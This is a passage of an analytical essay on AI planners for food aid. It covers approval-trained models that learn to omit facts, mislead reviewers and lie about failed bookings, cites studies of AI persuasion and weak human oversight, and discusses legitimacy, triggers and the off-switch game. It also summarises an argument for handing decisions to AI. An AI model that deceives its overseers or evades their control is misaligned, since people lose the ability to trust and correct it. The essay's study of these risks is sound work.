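In the three-district example, the most-people plan feeds 5,333 people but nobody in C. It was a worse proposal than equal coverage because it had only a 30 percent chance of acceptance. Suppose the planner also writes the governors' briefing, which gives the total and the delivery dates for A and B but doesn't mention C. The governor of C may still ask about his district, so assume the chance of acceptance rises to 80 percent rather than 100. Since 2,000 people are fed if the governors refuse, the expected number fed rises from 3,000 to 0.8 × 5,333 + 0.2 × 2,000, or about 4,667. This is more than the 3,552 expected under equal coverage.

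Every figure in that briefing could be true, and the plan is unchanged. The omission would benefit the planner even if it raised acceptance to only 50 percent, because the most-people plan does better than equal coverage once acceptance passes about 47 percent.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a language model drafts the briefings, and the office trains the next version on the drafts that led to approval. Drafts that happen to skip C are approved more often, so they make up more of the training data, and the next version skips C more often. Someone inspecting the system would find only an instruction to write briefings that officials approve.

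The plan feeds more people this month, but the governors might have refused it precisely because C is the hungriest. The gain also may not last, because people in C will soon notice that no food has come. If the governors then refuse every plan the following month, the agency feeds 2,000 people instead of 3,552. That loses 1,552 rations, more than the 1,115 it gained by leaving C out. A planner scored on each month separately would not factor in that loss when choosing this month's plan.

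### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that this process can confuse: whether an answer is right, whether a person with limited time judges it right, and what the reward model predicts. Training directly raises only the reward model's prediction. For a food planner, the equivalents are whether the plan is good, whether the director signs it, and the software's estimate of whether she will.

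Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and had people check the results. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and programmers had ten minutes to judge a piece of code. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval did:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers judged right, before training | After training |
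|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model made up evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but still passed the few simple tests that people tended to write. The programmers spent slightly longer checking this code than the untrained model's but still made more mistakes.

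These results are weaker than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code also never gave the reward model the passage. When they fixed both problems in one of the reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

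The experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but it may resemble an aid office more closely than its designers intended. The reward model had no access to the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. A director who approves a plan after reading only a summary is in much the same position.

#### Misleading only the people it works on

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported the failure. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. When the researchers used another model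 to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to detect.

In another set-up, only 2 percent of the users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to help, even when they made up 75 percent of it.

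If one director in fifty signs without reading, a planner trained this way could learn to leave District C out of her briefings only, and an auditor who sampled the other forty-nine directors' briefings would find nothing wrong. The experiment shows that training can produce such a strategy, but its users were simulated, so it doesn't show how often real officials would reward it.

In a milder case involving a released product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it made the model excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

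### Persuasion by volume

A planner that can discuss its plan with an official can also try to win approval by persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current models are, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, then rated it again.

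The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate test with real money, an AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

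The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters coached on its methods disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

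It is less clear how much a planner would gain by tailoring its case to a particular official. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found personalised messages much more persuasive and another that found only small effects.

The AI's influence on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring about public opinion but not about approvals, because a director only has to stay persuaded until she signs the plan, and the trucks may leave the next day.

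The participants were online survey volunteers who discussed British policy with an AI. A director who has run a country office for years may be harder to persuade. The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, so the experiment shows what models can do when asked, not what a planner would do unasked. But an office that scores its planner by how often its plans are approved comes close to asking it to persuade.

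Limiting the length of briefings could, on its own, make the omission worse. A planner with half a page has to omit something, and it has a reason to leave out District C, which lowers its score.

### What a reviewer catches

Agencies usually answer these worries by promising that a person will check the plan. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other available information shows that it is wrong, can make this check unreliable. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a director overlooks C because it isn't in the briefing. It also leads to commission errors, in which she follows bad advice despite evidence against it, for example by sending trucks down a road that her own drivers have reported closed.

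*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress the official's freedom to disagree, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research contradicts this. People reject good advice, follow bad advice, and often make the result worse when they override the algorithm. Reviewers may also have too little time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his point that overseers have many cases and tight schedules.

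His second argument is about what a weak check does to everyone else. A rule that a person must review each decision makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. If the omission of C came to light, the agency could point to the director's signature, though she signed a briefing that never mentioned the district. (Who is legally responsible is a separate question.)

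#### The screeners who overrode the score

The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. A fault in the database queries sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

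The workers hadn't relied on the displayed score alone. When it was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of reports for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. The investigations suggest they were right. In that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

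They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to decline a report that the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, so they were only somewhat more likely to decline a report when the flag was wrong.

Green cites this study as an exception, and the workers' circumstances help explain it. They heard the calls themselves and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these factors mattered, and they wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. A director who can phone the governors and open the register is in a similar position, unlike one who has only the planner's briefing.

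Another reason not to expect Allegheny's results from a planner trained on approval is that the training removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. A database fault can cause both kinds. The same careful director could therefore catch many of the errors caused by a database fault but very few of the planner's.

### Remedies, tried and untried

The simplest remedy is to have separate software, rather than the planner, brief the governors. It could fill in a fixed form that starts from the register of people in need and lists every district, with the number fed and the number left out. The governors would then see "0 of 2,000" beside district C, acceptance would fall back to 30 percent, and equal coverage would again be the better proposal. Nobody appears to have tested such a form on aid officials. It would be easy to try, but it works only if C is on the register.

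An official could also ask for rival plans. WFP's analysts gave managers in Yemen such alternatives in a grid of rations and costs, though to help them choose, not to guard against a misleading planner. Related methods have language models debate each other or criticise each other's answers while a person judges. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these methods on errors subtle enough to mislead. A planner that also writes the rival plan could supply a bad one, so the rival plan should come from different software or from staff.

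Questioning the planner is a weaker check than it seems. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and may change it even when the person is mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's ratings can train this agreement into a model. If the director asks "are you sure about C?" and the planner changes its plan, she can't tell from the reply whether she has found a mistake or made it drop a good plan, so she has to compare both versions with the data.

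Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing why it needs the algorithm, show evidence that its human reviewers can do what it expects of them, and win public approval. A food agency could gather the evidence about its reviewers by planting flawed plans among the real ones and checking whether directors sign them, stopping any signed ones before the orders go out. If directors signed eight of twenty plans that secretly left out a district, the agency would know that their signatures offered little protection.

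#### Checking what happened

Allegheny offers a partial precedent for independent checks of outcomes, because social workers there visited families and formed their own view. But they visited only families whose reports the call workers had sent for investigation, so the visits couldn't show which children the call workers had wrongly passed over. An aid agency would repeat the mistake if it surveyed only people who received food. Under the most-people plan, it might hear from thousands of satisfied households in A and B and from nobody in C. The survey has to include people who got nothing, and the planner should not help choose whom to ask.

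Researchers have tested rewarding results instead of approval more directly than any other remedy. Wen and colleagues report that models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that could see a table of products that its simulated customers could not. Customers scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid for buying a suitable one. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training made them more satisfied but lowered their average score below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. In one case the assistant falsely said that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

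The researchers then simulated the purchase and showed customers how it had turned out before they rated the conversation. Satisfaction and the true score now rose together, and the assistant admitted that none of the products had 8K resolution. The difference between the two kinds of rating is, in simplified form:

rating before the outcome = Σ b(s | advice) × U(s)

rating after the outcome = Σ P(s) × U(s)

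Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "this product has 8K resolution", and U(s) is how good the purchase is in that state. In the first line, b is what the customer believes after hearing the advice, so the assistant can raise its rating by changing her beliefs. In the second, P comes from a simulation that is not given the advice, so the assistant can raise its rating only by leading her to a better purchase. The main experiments used a software model in place of customers, but Liang and colleagues also report better results and higher satisfaction in a study with people.

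Food aid is harder, because a plan's results may take months to appear and a simulation can leave out whatever its designers forgot. It also matters which result the agency rewards. If it rewards the planner for the number of people fed, the planner still gains by leaving C out of the briefing, because 4,667 people are fed instead of 3,552. This reward stops a planner from gaining by overselling a plan that will fail, but not from gaining by hiding the part of a successful plan that the governors would have refused. The agency could instead ask all three governors to rate the plan after the trucks return, when the governor of C will know what his district received.

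## Does acceptance make an allocation legitimate?

Suppose the planner's briefing hides nothing. It shows that district C will be allocated nothing, and the country director reads it and signs. The planner has obtained her approval honestly, but approval is different from legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others. Philosophers disagree about what gives anyone that right. An official's acceptance is not enough on any of the main accounts, and on some it hardly matters.

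The case for thinking that it is enough runs like this:

1. The principal has authority over the food.
2. The principal knowingly and freely accepted the plan.
3. An agency may carry out whatever an authorised principal knowingly and freely accepts.
4. So the agency may carry out the plan.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### A governor, an official and a crowd

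A governor has legal control of his province's grain reserve. One district voted for his rival, so he tells the AI planner to give that district a weight of zero. He reads the resulting plan and signs it without pressure from anyone. The first two premises hold, and the district starves. If carrying out the plan is wrong, the third premise is false.

A defender of the argument could reply that the governor's authority never covered starving people over their votes, so the first premise is false. But then nobody can tell whether he had authority without first judging whether the plan is acceptable, so his signature can't settle whether the plan is legitimate. The argument works better if a law sets limits in advance, such as a ban on dividing food by political loyalty. A principal's acceptance can then settle which of the permitted plans goes ahead.

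Suppose an official has hundreds of plans on her desk and signs each one in ten seconds. She has the authority and nobody forces her, but she doesn't know what she is accepting, so the second premise fails. Counting only the signatures of people who had read everything would be too strict, since no large agency could work that way. She may instead have knowingly accepted the way the plans are made. If she chose the weights, saw how the planner did last winter and knows who checks it, her quick signature rests on that earlier decision. If she did none of this, her signature releases the food from the warehouse but is little evidence that she knowingly accepted anything.

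The third case involves hungry people in Uganda's Bidi Bidi settlement, which hosts more than 270,000 South Sudanese refugees. WFP collected biometric data from people who came there for food. *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems* (Ragnet, 2024), an opinion article, reports that many felt they had to provide the data in order to eat, but it doesn't say how many. Many also didn't understand how the agency used or stored their data.

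Consent can be valid even when someone has no good alternative. A patient who will die without an operation can validly agree to it, but her agreement would not cover a demand that she also sign over her house. Similarly, a hungry woman who takes a ration agrees to take it, but not to the fingerprint scan, the size of the ration, or the decision that her cousin's district gets nothing. Refusing would only have left her hungry, so when people queue without protest, it shows only that half a ration is better than none. She is also not a principal, so the argument does not apply to her anyway.

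### Consent

One response to these cases is to ask for better consent, and to ask it of the people subject to the decision. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defends a version of this that he draws from John Locke. He is writing about states, and he distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is of a morally acceptable kind and preferable to having no state. It is legitimate if it has the right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. Legitimacy depends on the state's dealings with each person, not on the general qualities that justify it, so a state can be legitimate for one person and not for her neighbour.

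Simmons compares the state to a business. A company can be efficient, generous and useful to its customers without gaining the right to bill someone who never signed up. By the same reasoning, a planner that halved deaths from hunger would be very valuable, but its results alone would not give it the right to direct anyone.

Simmons argues that consent creates such a right only if it is free and informed. He also reads Locke as holding that nobody can bind himself by consenting to an immoral arrangement. The governor consents to an immoral arrangement, the hurried official isn't informed, and the crowd isn't free.

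Many social scientists, following Max Weber, instead call a regime legitimate when its subjects regard it as legitimate. Simmons objects that a regime could then create its own legitimacy through indoctrination. An AI planner could do the same by leaving bad news out of its briefings. An agency can use high satisfaction among recipients to help predict whether a plan will run smoothly, but not to establish its right to decide.

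The main opposing argument Simmons considers is Immanuel Kant's, that people's rights are insecure unless they live under a common authority, so everyone has a duty to accept one, whether they want to or not. Simmons replies that this shows at most that people need some authority, not that they must obey the particular one that claims their territory. The parallel argument in a famine is that armed men will take the food unless there is a shared plan. That need for coordination likewise doesn't show that WFP, rather than a local relief committee, should divide the food.

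A plan that leaves people out is also unlikely to win everyone's consent. The 2,000 people in C won't agree to get nothing. If consent is the only source of legitimacy, every division of the 6,000 units is illegitimate for somebody, and consent can't help an official choose between them. In *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, Fives argues against Simmons that legitimate authority has several grounds, including distributive justice, and that other reasons can defeat even obligations people took on voluntarily. This view suits food aid better because it lets an official defend a fair division to people who never agreed to it.

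The comparison also depends on whether an aid agency is enough like a state. A person who gives away her own bread doesn't need permission from the people who get none. But an agency that controls nearly all the food in a district and keeps it under armed guard has much more power over the people there than an ordinary giver does.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his account, the service conception, authority exists to help the people under it. Simmons quotes the central claim from one of Raz's earlier books, that someone who follows a legitimate authority is "more likely to act successfully for the reasons which apply to him".

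Suppose the director has good reason to send the first trucks to the district where hunger is worst. On her own she picks the right district seven times in ten, and the planner picks it nine times in ten. If she follows the planner only when it agrees with her, she is still right only seven times in ten. To do better, she has to follow it even when she disagrees. The planner's authority comes entirely from its record, so her approval adds nothing to it.

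So Raz's account could strongly favour an accurate planner, but only for part of the job. Staff can check a forecast against a later survey, and a route against whether the truck arrived. They have no similar way to check whether it is right to feed the most people or to serve the worst-off first, and a planner's good record on roads is no evidence that it makes that choice correctly.

Authority of this kind also varies from person to person. A driver wants to get the food through safely, and a planner that knows the roads can help him do it. A mother in C has a strong reason to feed her children, and a plan that sends nothing to C doesn't help her do that. She also has reasons not to take food from other hungry people, but they are less hungry than her children. So the plan may have authority over the driver but not over her.

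Critics say Raz has described good advice rather than a right to give orders. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, argues that Raz's principle fails as a test both of whom a person should accept as an authority and of whether a state is legitimate. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss a related attack by Stephen Darwall, who thinks authority depends on how people stand towards one another. For example, a neighbour's understanding of money doesn't give her the right to order anyone to save, even if her advice about savings is excellent.

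Raz answers in part by limiting his account to matters where getting the decision right is more important than deciding for oneself. People should choose their own spouses even if an expert would choose better, but few would insist on working out for themselves which mushrooms are poisonous. Finding the hungriest district seems more like identifying poisonous mushrooms. This limit doesn't fully answer the critics, who can still ask who gave the planner its position. An official can also rely on a better guide only if she can tell that it is better, so the account gives little support for relying on a planner whose record nobody can check.

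### Fair rationing without agreement

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin began with the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to ration. In work on American health insurers in the 1990s, they asked what would make a refusal of treatment legitimate when no principle commands general agreement. They proposed four conditions:

1. Public reasons. The body that rations publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
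2. Relevance. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would recognise as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
3. Appeal. People can challenge a decision, and the body can revise it when new evidence or arguments come up.
4. Enforcement. Somebody makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

The governor's plan fails the relevance condition, because nobody in the rival district could accept "you voted for the wrong man" as a reason to starve. The plan that feeds the most people could pass, because people in C can recognise that a ration there costs three times as much as one in A and that money is short, even if they still believe that the hungriest should come first. They can reject the plan as long as they are able to accept that its reason is relevant. Telangana's handling of ration cards failed on at least two counts, since the state kept its software secret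 and left Bismillah Bee's renewal undecided for four years.

An agency could meet all four conditions and still send nothing to the hungriest 2,000 people. If that is unjust, it remains unjust after the agency publishes its reasons. Daniels and Sabin can answer that reasonable people disagree about whether it is unjust, and that a fair process lets the losing side keep arguing. This answer is much weaker in a famine than in a dispute over an insurance claim, because some of the people who lose may die before anyone hears their appeal. An agency can reduce the problem by hearing objections to the rule before the hungry season, while there is still time to change it.

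### The objection to rule by algorithm

An AI planner could weaken legitimacy even if officials approve every plan. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information used in public decisions and so limit how people can take part. He argues that decision procedures are legitimate only if people can take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both.

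Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to any shelf with space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but none of them could find an item without the software. He thinks that in public decisions, people must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses, not just know its purpose. A family that loses its ration would need to be told more than that the score identifies the poorest households.

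Danaher grants that algorithms can produce better results and, with careful design, less biased ones. He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Some models are too complex for anyone to review, and if only specialists can understand the others, power passes to the specialists. People already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise to overcome if possible. He worries that data tools will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

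His objection applies to some planners much more than others. Optimus has an objective and a list of constraints, and a governor can ask what would happen if C got 500 rations. A language model that only produces a list of villages can't be examined in this way, because the reasons it gives may not be what determined the list. A human committee that meets in private can be just as hard to question, so replacing it with a planner that publishes its weights could make the decision easier to understand.

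#### What the powerful must explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also objects to opaque systems, but he doesn't think people need to understand the software's inner workings. He judges power by what it is for, how its holders use it, and whether they have the right to use it. A plan that feeds the right people meets the first standard, but it can still fail the second if nobody can contest it, and the third if a contractor set the weights without a mandate.

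Lazar argues that a community's authorisation of power, like consent, must be informed, and that people must be able to tell it was given and to withdraw it. He imagines a town that secretly chooses 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish, the passer-by can't tell whether the order has authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give it any.

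People who govern through software therefore owe the public an explanation of which rules and evidence the software used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and who made the decisions behind it. They should also show whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. In the three-district example, raising C's weight from 2.9 to 3.1 took every ration away from A, and an agency that published only the final plan would conceal how arbitrary that plan was.

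One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake. Most patients would choose a drug that works over a worse one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that drugs are a special case: trials can test them, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Food aid is only partly similar. Researchers can test forecasts and have run trials of ways to select households, but a donor, a governor and a family in C want different things. The drug comparison therefore supports trusting a tested forecast more than trusting a division of the food.

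Lazar's account assumes a democratic community that can authorise power and take it back. WFP answers to governments on its board and to donors, and a South Sudanese refugee in Uganda can't vote out either. Ragnet proposes local committees with the power to change or reject AI systems, which would give refugees some of the control that citizens get from elections. She rejects the objection that emergencies leave no time for this, arguing that systems that ignore local conditions also do harm. This harm is a good reason to set up the committees before an emergency, but it doesn't show that they could work quickly during one.

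### The case for handing decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, takes the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay published by the research organisation Forethought. The blogger argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and revise their values when they find good reasons to, because such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The blogger compares keeping a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

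The author rejects the charge that this would disenfranchise people, replying that voters already hand power to representatives, that children can't vote, and that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to better decisions. The author calls this last claim plausible but doesn't argue for it at length. The author and Lazar disagree mainly about this claim, since Lazar thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

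In the chess comparison, a veto can only get in the way because Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning. That reasoning doesn't carry over to the governors of A and C, who disagree about the goal. A veto by C's governor might lower the total number of people fed, but it could also stop the others from treating his district's hunger as worth nothing. The author would answer that a wise enough AI could find the right goal, or a fair compromise if there isn't one. Whoever built or controlled the AI would then have a strong motive to influence its choice, and the author suggests guarding against this by requiring several companies' systems to agree.

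Most of the essay concerns the distant future, and it gives little support for letting a planner divide next winter's food. The author would hand over decisions only to systems that have a record on lower-stakes decisions and strong evidence of good motives, stable preferences and skill in moral reasoning. The author says current AI lacks stable preferences. The small models that ranked the same homeless families differently on two runs are an example of this instability. The author also wants people to be able to take control back if the handover comes early.

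### Whose acceptance counts?

The accounts give acceptance very different work to do:

| Account | What acceptance contributes | Whose acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Creates the right to decide, if it is free and informed and the plan is morally acceptable | Each person subject to the decision |
| Authority as a service | Nothing in itself | Nobody's, but the planner must serve the reasons of each person it directs |
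| Fair rationing | Support for the reasons as relevant, even from people who oppose the plan | Fair-minded people, including those who lose out |
| Objection to algocracy | Little, unless people can understand and challenge the decision | The people affected |
| Duty to explain | Authorises those in power, for as long as people can withdraw it | The political community |
| Handing over | Little beyond any improvement in the decisions | Perhaps nobody's, once the AI has met the conditions |

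Under all of these accounts, an official's signature doesn't settle whether a plan is legitimate. She is still needed, because several plans may pass every test and somebody has to choose between them. If she has a mandate and people know who she is, they can argue with her and ask for her removal, which they can't do if the choice comes from an unexplained setting in the software.

The governor of C is a harder case. If people in his district elected him and can remove him, he has some claim to accept a bad month on their behalf in return for priority in the next. If the capital appointed him, he can accept the plan only for himself. All three governors could then approve the plan that feeds the most people, and the 2,000 people it leaves out would still not have accepted it.

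## What may a planner do when nobody can answer in time?

An official can approve a plan, and a governor can dispute it, only if somebody can reach them. A flood can bring down the phone masts on the night the trucks need to leave. If people see the flood coming, they can agree beforehand what should happen, and the planner then carries out their decision. Otherwise, the planner may have to act alone or not at all. Whether it should act depends on how much harm a delay would do, how bad a mistake would be, and whether anyone could undo it.

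### Agreeing before the flood

Relief agencies call this kind of advance agreement anticipatory action. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe its three parts: a trigger based on a forecast, a plan that says who will do what, and money that a donor has already set aside. They studied what happened when WFP used it on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, with money from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. There were two triggers:

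1. Readiness. On 4 July, forecasts gave a better than even chance that the river would soon pass a level it reaches about once in five years, and stay there for three days. WFP staff began phoning households on existing lists to check their details.
2. Activation. On 11 July, the five-day forecast put the water above 20.35 metres, which is 0.85 metres over the government's danger level. This released the money.

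WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak, and eventually paid 23,434 households. Each got 4,500 taka ($53, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*), enough for about two weeks of food. In the 2019 floods, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues measured the effect by comparing recipients with households on the same lists that got nothing because they had no working account with bKash, the only mobile-money company WFP had hired. In 29 percent of the households without accounts, an adult went a whole day without eating during the flood. Households that WFP sent cash to were 62 percent less likely to report this and 23 percent more likely to have moved their livestock to safety. About three months later, 84 percent of the households sent cash had given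 their children three meals the day before, against 80 percent of the others, but their adults' diets were no better and they had borrowed about as much. After five months the difference in children's meals had gone, though adults in the households sent cash were now eating better than those in the others.

The study wasn't a randomised trial. Recipients were slightly better educated than non-recipients, and the two groups may have differed in ways the survey missed. The study also compared cash with no cash, so it can't show that cash before a flood does more good than the same amount a week after. An earlier version, *The importance of being early*, by Pople, Hill and colleagues, reported that acting even one day earlier improved welfare. The 2026 version treats that result as exploratory because it doesn't hold after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

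The arrangement also left people out. WFP reached 38,000 households by phone but paid about three fifths of them. Hiring a single payment company saved time but also affected who got money, and there was little chance to reconsider that choice in the ten days between the first trigger and the first payment.

*The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism* (Van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou, 2020) describes the machine-learning model that the Red Cross uses for its typhoon trigger in the Philippines. The model was trained on 27 past typhoons and uses about 40 facts, such as wind speed and roof materials, to predict which municipalities will lose more than 10 percent of their houses. Its designers preferred false alarms to missed disasters. If the typhoon turns away, the Philippine Red Cross doesn't have to return the money, and its plan favours actions that help people even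 after a false alarm.

People still make several decisions under this arrangement. Local committees choose the households. A Red Cross committee approved the plan in November 2019 for two years, after which the Philippine Red Cross had to update and resubmit it. Plans that start more than three days ahead should include a way to stop if the forecast changes. But people can agree to a rule and still misunderstand its output. Decision-makers read the model's maps, sent 72 hours before landfall, as exact forecasts, although the accompanying text explained how uncertain they were.

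### The drought that Malawi's insurance missed

A rule agreed in advance can contain a mistake that nobody notices until the emergency comes. Malawi's government bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer that African Union states set up. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, Malawi paid $4.7 million for a policy that would pay out if the insurer's model found that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. Malawi would then receive a share of the cost above that amount, up to $30 million.

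The model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a typical crop had got enough water. It then converted any shortfall into a number of people affected, and that number into a cost. In Malawi's version, the typical crop was maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen. But many farmers had switched to a 90-day maize, which researchers later estimated made up 60 percent of the maize planted. Unlike the slower maize, it doesn't have time to recover if the rain stops for a few weeks and then returns, and the timing of the rain in 2016 was especially bad for it.

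Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the government and UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated 20,594, about 1.5 percent of the number needed to trigger a payment. It placed them in the centre of the country, but the field studies found that the south was worst hit.

Malawi had planned to receive any payment in May, so that food distribution could start by August. It got nothing, and the insurer had no set procedure for reviewing the result. The insurer and Malawian researchers surveyed households, found the error and corrected the crop assumption. African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payment of about $8.1 million in mid-November, under an amended policy. The money arrived in January 2017, eight months after the field assessment. It was more than the premium but only about 2 percent of the $395 million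 the government expected the response to cost.

African Risk Capacity said that its model had worked as expected with the settings Malawi had chosen, and according to VOA, it rejected ActionAid's findings. Reeves thinks the maize was not the only problem, because the model also left out rising food prices and the damage from the previous year's floods and drought. His view has some support, since even the corrected model estimated that only 2 million people were affected. But the model covered only people affected by that season's drought, while the field assessment counted everyone who would be short of food, so the two figures would not have matched exactly anyway.

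Malawi's officials had agreed to the maize assumption, but Reeves reports that they had also repeatedly asked the insurer for more help in understanding the model. They had therefore accepted a rule without being able to see what it would do in a year like 2016. Replaying past droughts would not have been enough to show them. The insurer's own interim analysis found that the mistake may have arisen because its staff had fitted the model to past droughts, when farmers grew the older maize. Officials also needed to see what the policy would pay if farmers changed crops or the rain came at the wrong time. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk body at the World Bank, tested how much the model's results depended on its inputs, including for maize in Malawi, but did not begin that work until November 2016.

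A review clause would have helped too. The policy could have said that if a field assessment found ten times as many people as the model estimated, a named panel would settle the matter within two weeks. The German government, one of the insurer's main backers, opposed any precedent for negotiating payments when the agreed conditions had not been met. Its worry is reasonable, because a rule that people can always renegotiate is slow and invites lobbying. A narrow clause with a deadline would avoid most of the delay and lobbying.

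Triggers have since spread. African Risk Capacity paid out $14.2 million for a drought in Malawi in the 2020–21 season, according to Atlas Magazine. In 2020, local governments in the Philippines could spend their quick-response funds only after a disaster struck, but a law passed in 2025 lets officials declare a "state of imminent disaster" and act on a forecast. Research on triggers is advancing more slowly than their use. Pople and colleagues credit much of the success in Bangladesh to unusually accurate river forecasts, and say it is still unclear how accurate a forecast must be for acting on it to work better than responding quickly after the disaster.

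### When is it worth waiting for an answer?

No trigger covers every emergency. Suppose a planner has a plan that nobody foresaw and can't reach the official who would approve it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied a simpler version of this problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The person knows how good the action is, and the robot doesn't. What the robot gains by waiting is:

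E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the true value of the action, doing nothing is worth 0, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of letting the person block the action whenever it is bad. The second is the value of the best choice the robot can make alone. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to let them stop it.

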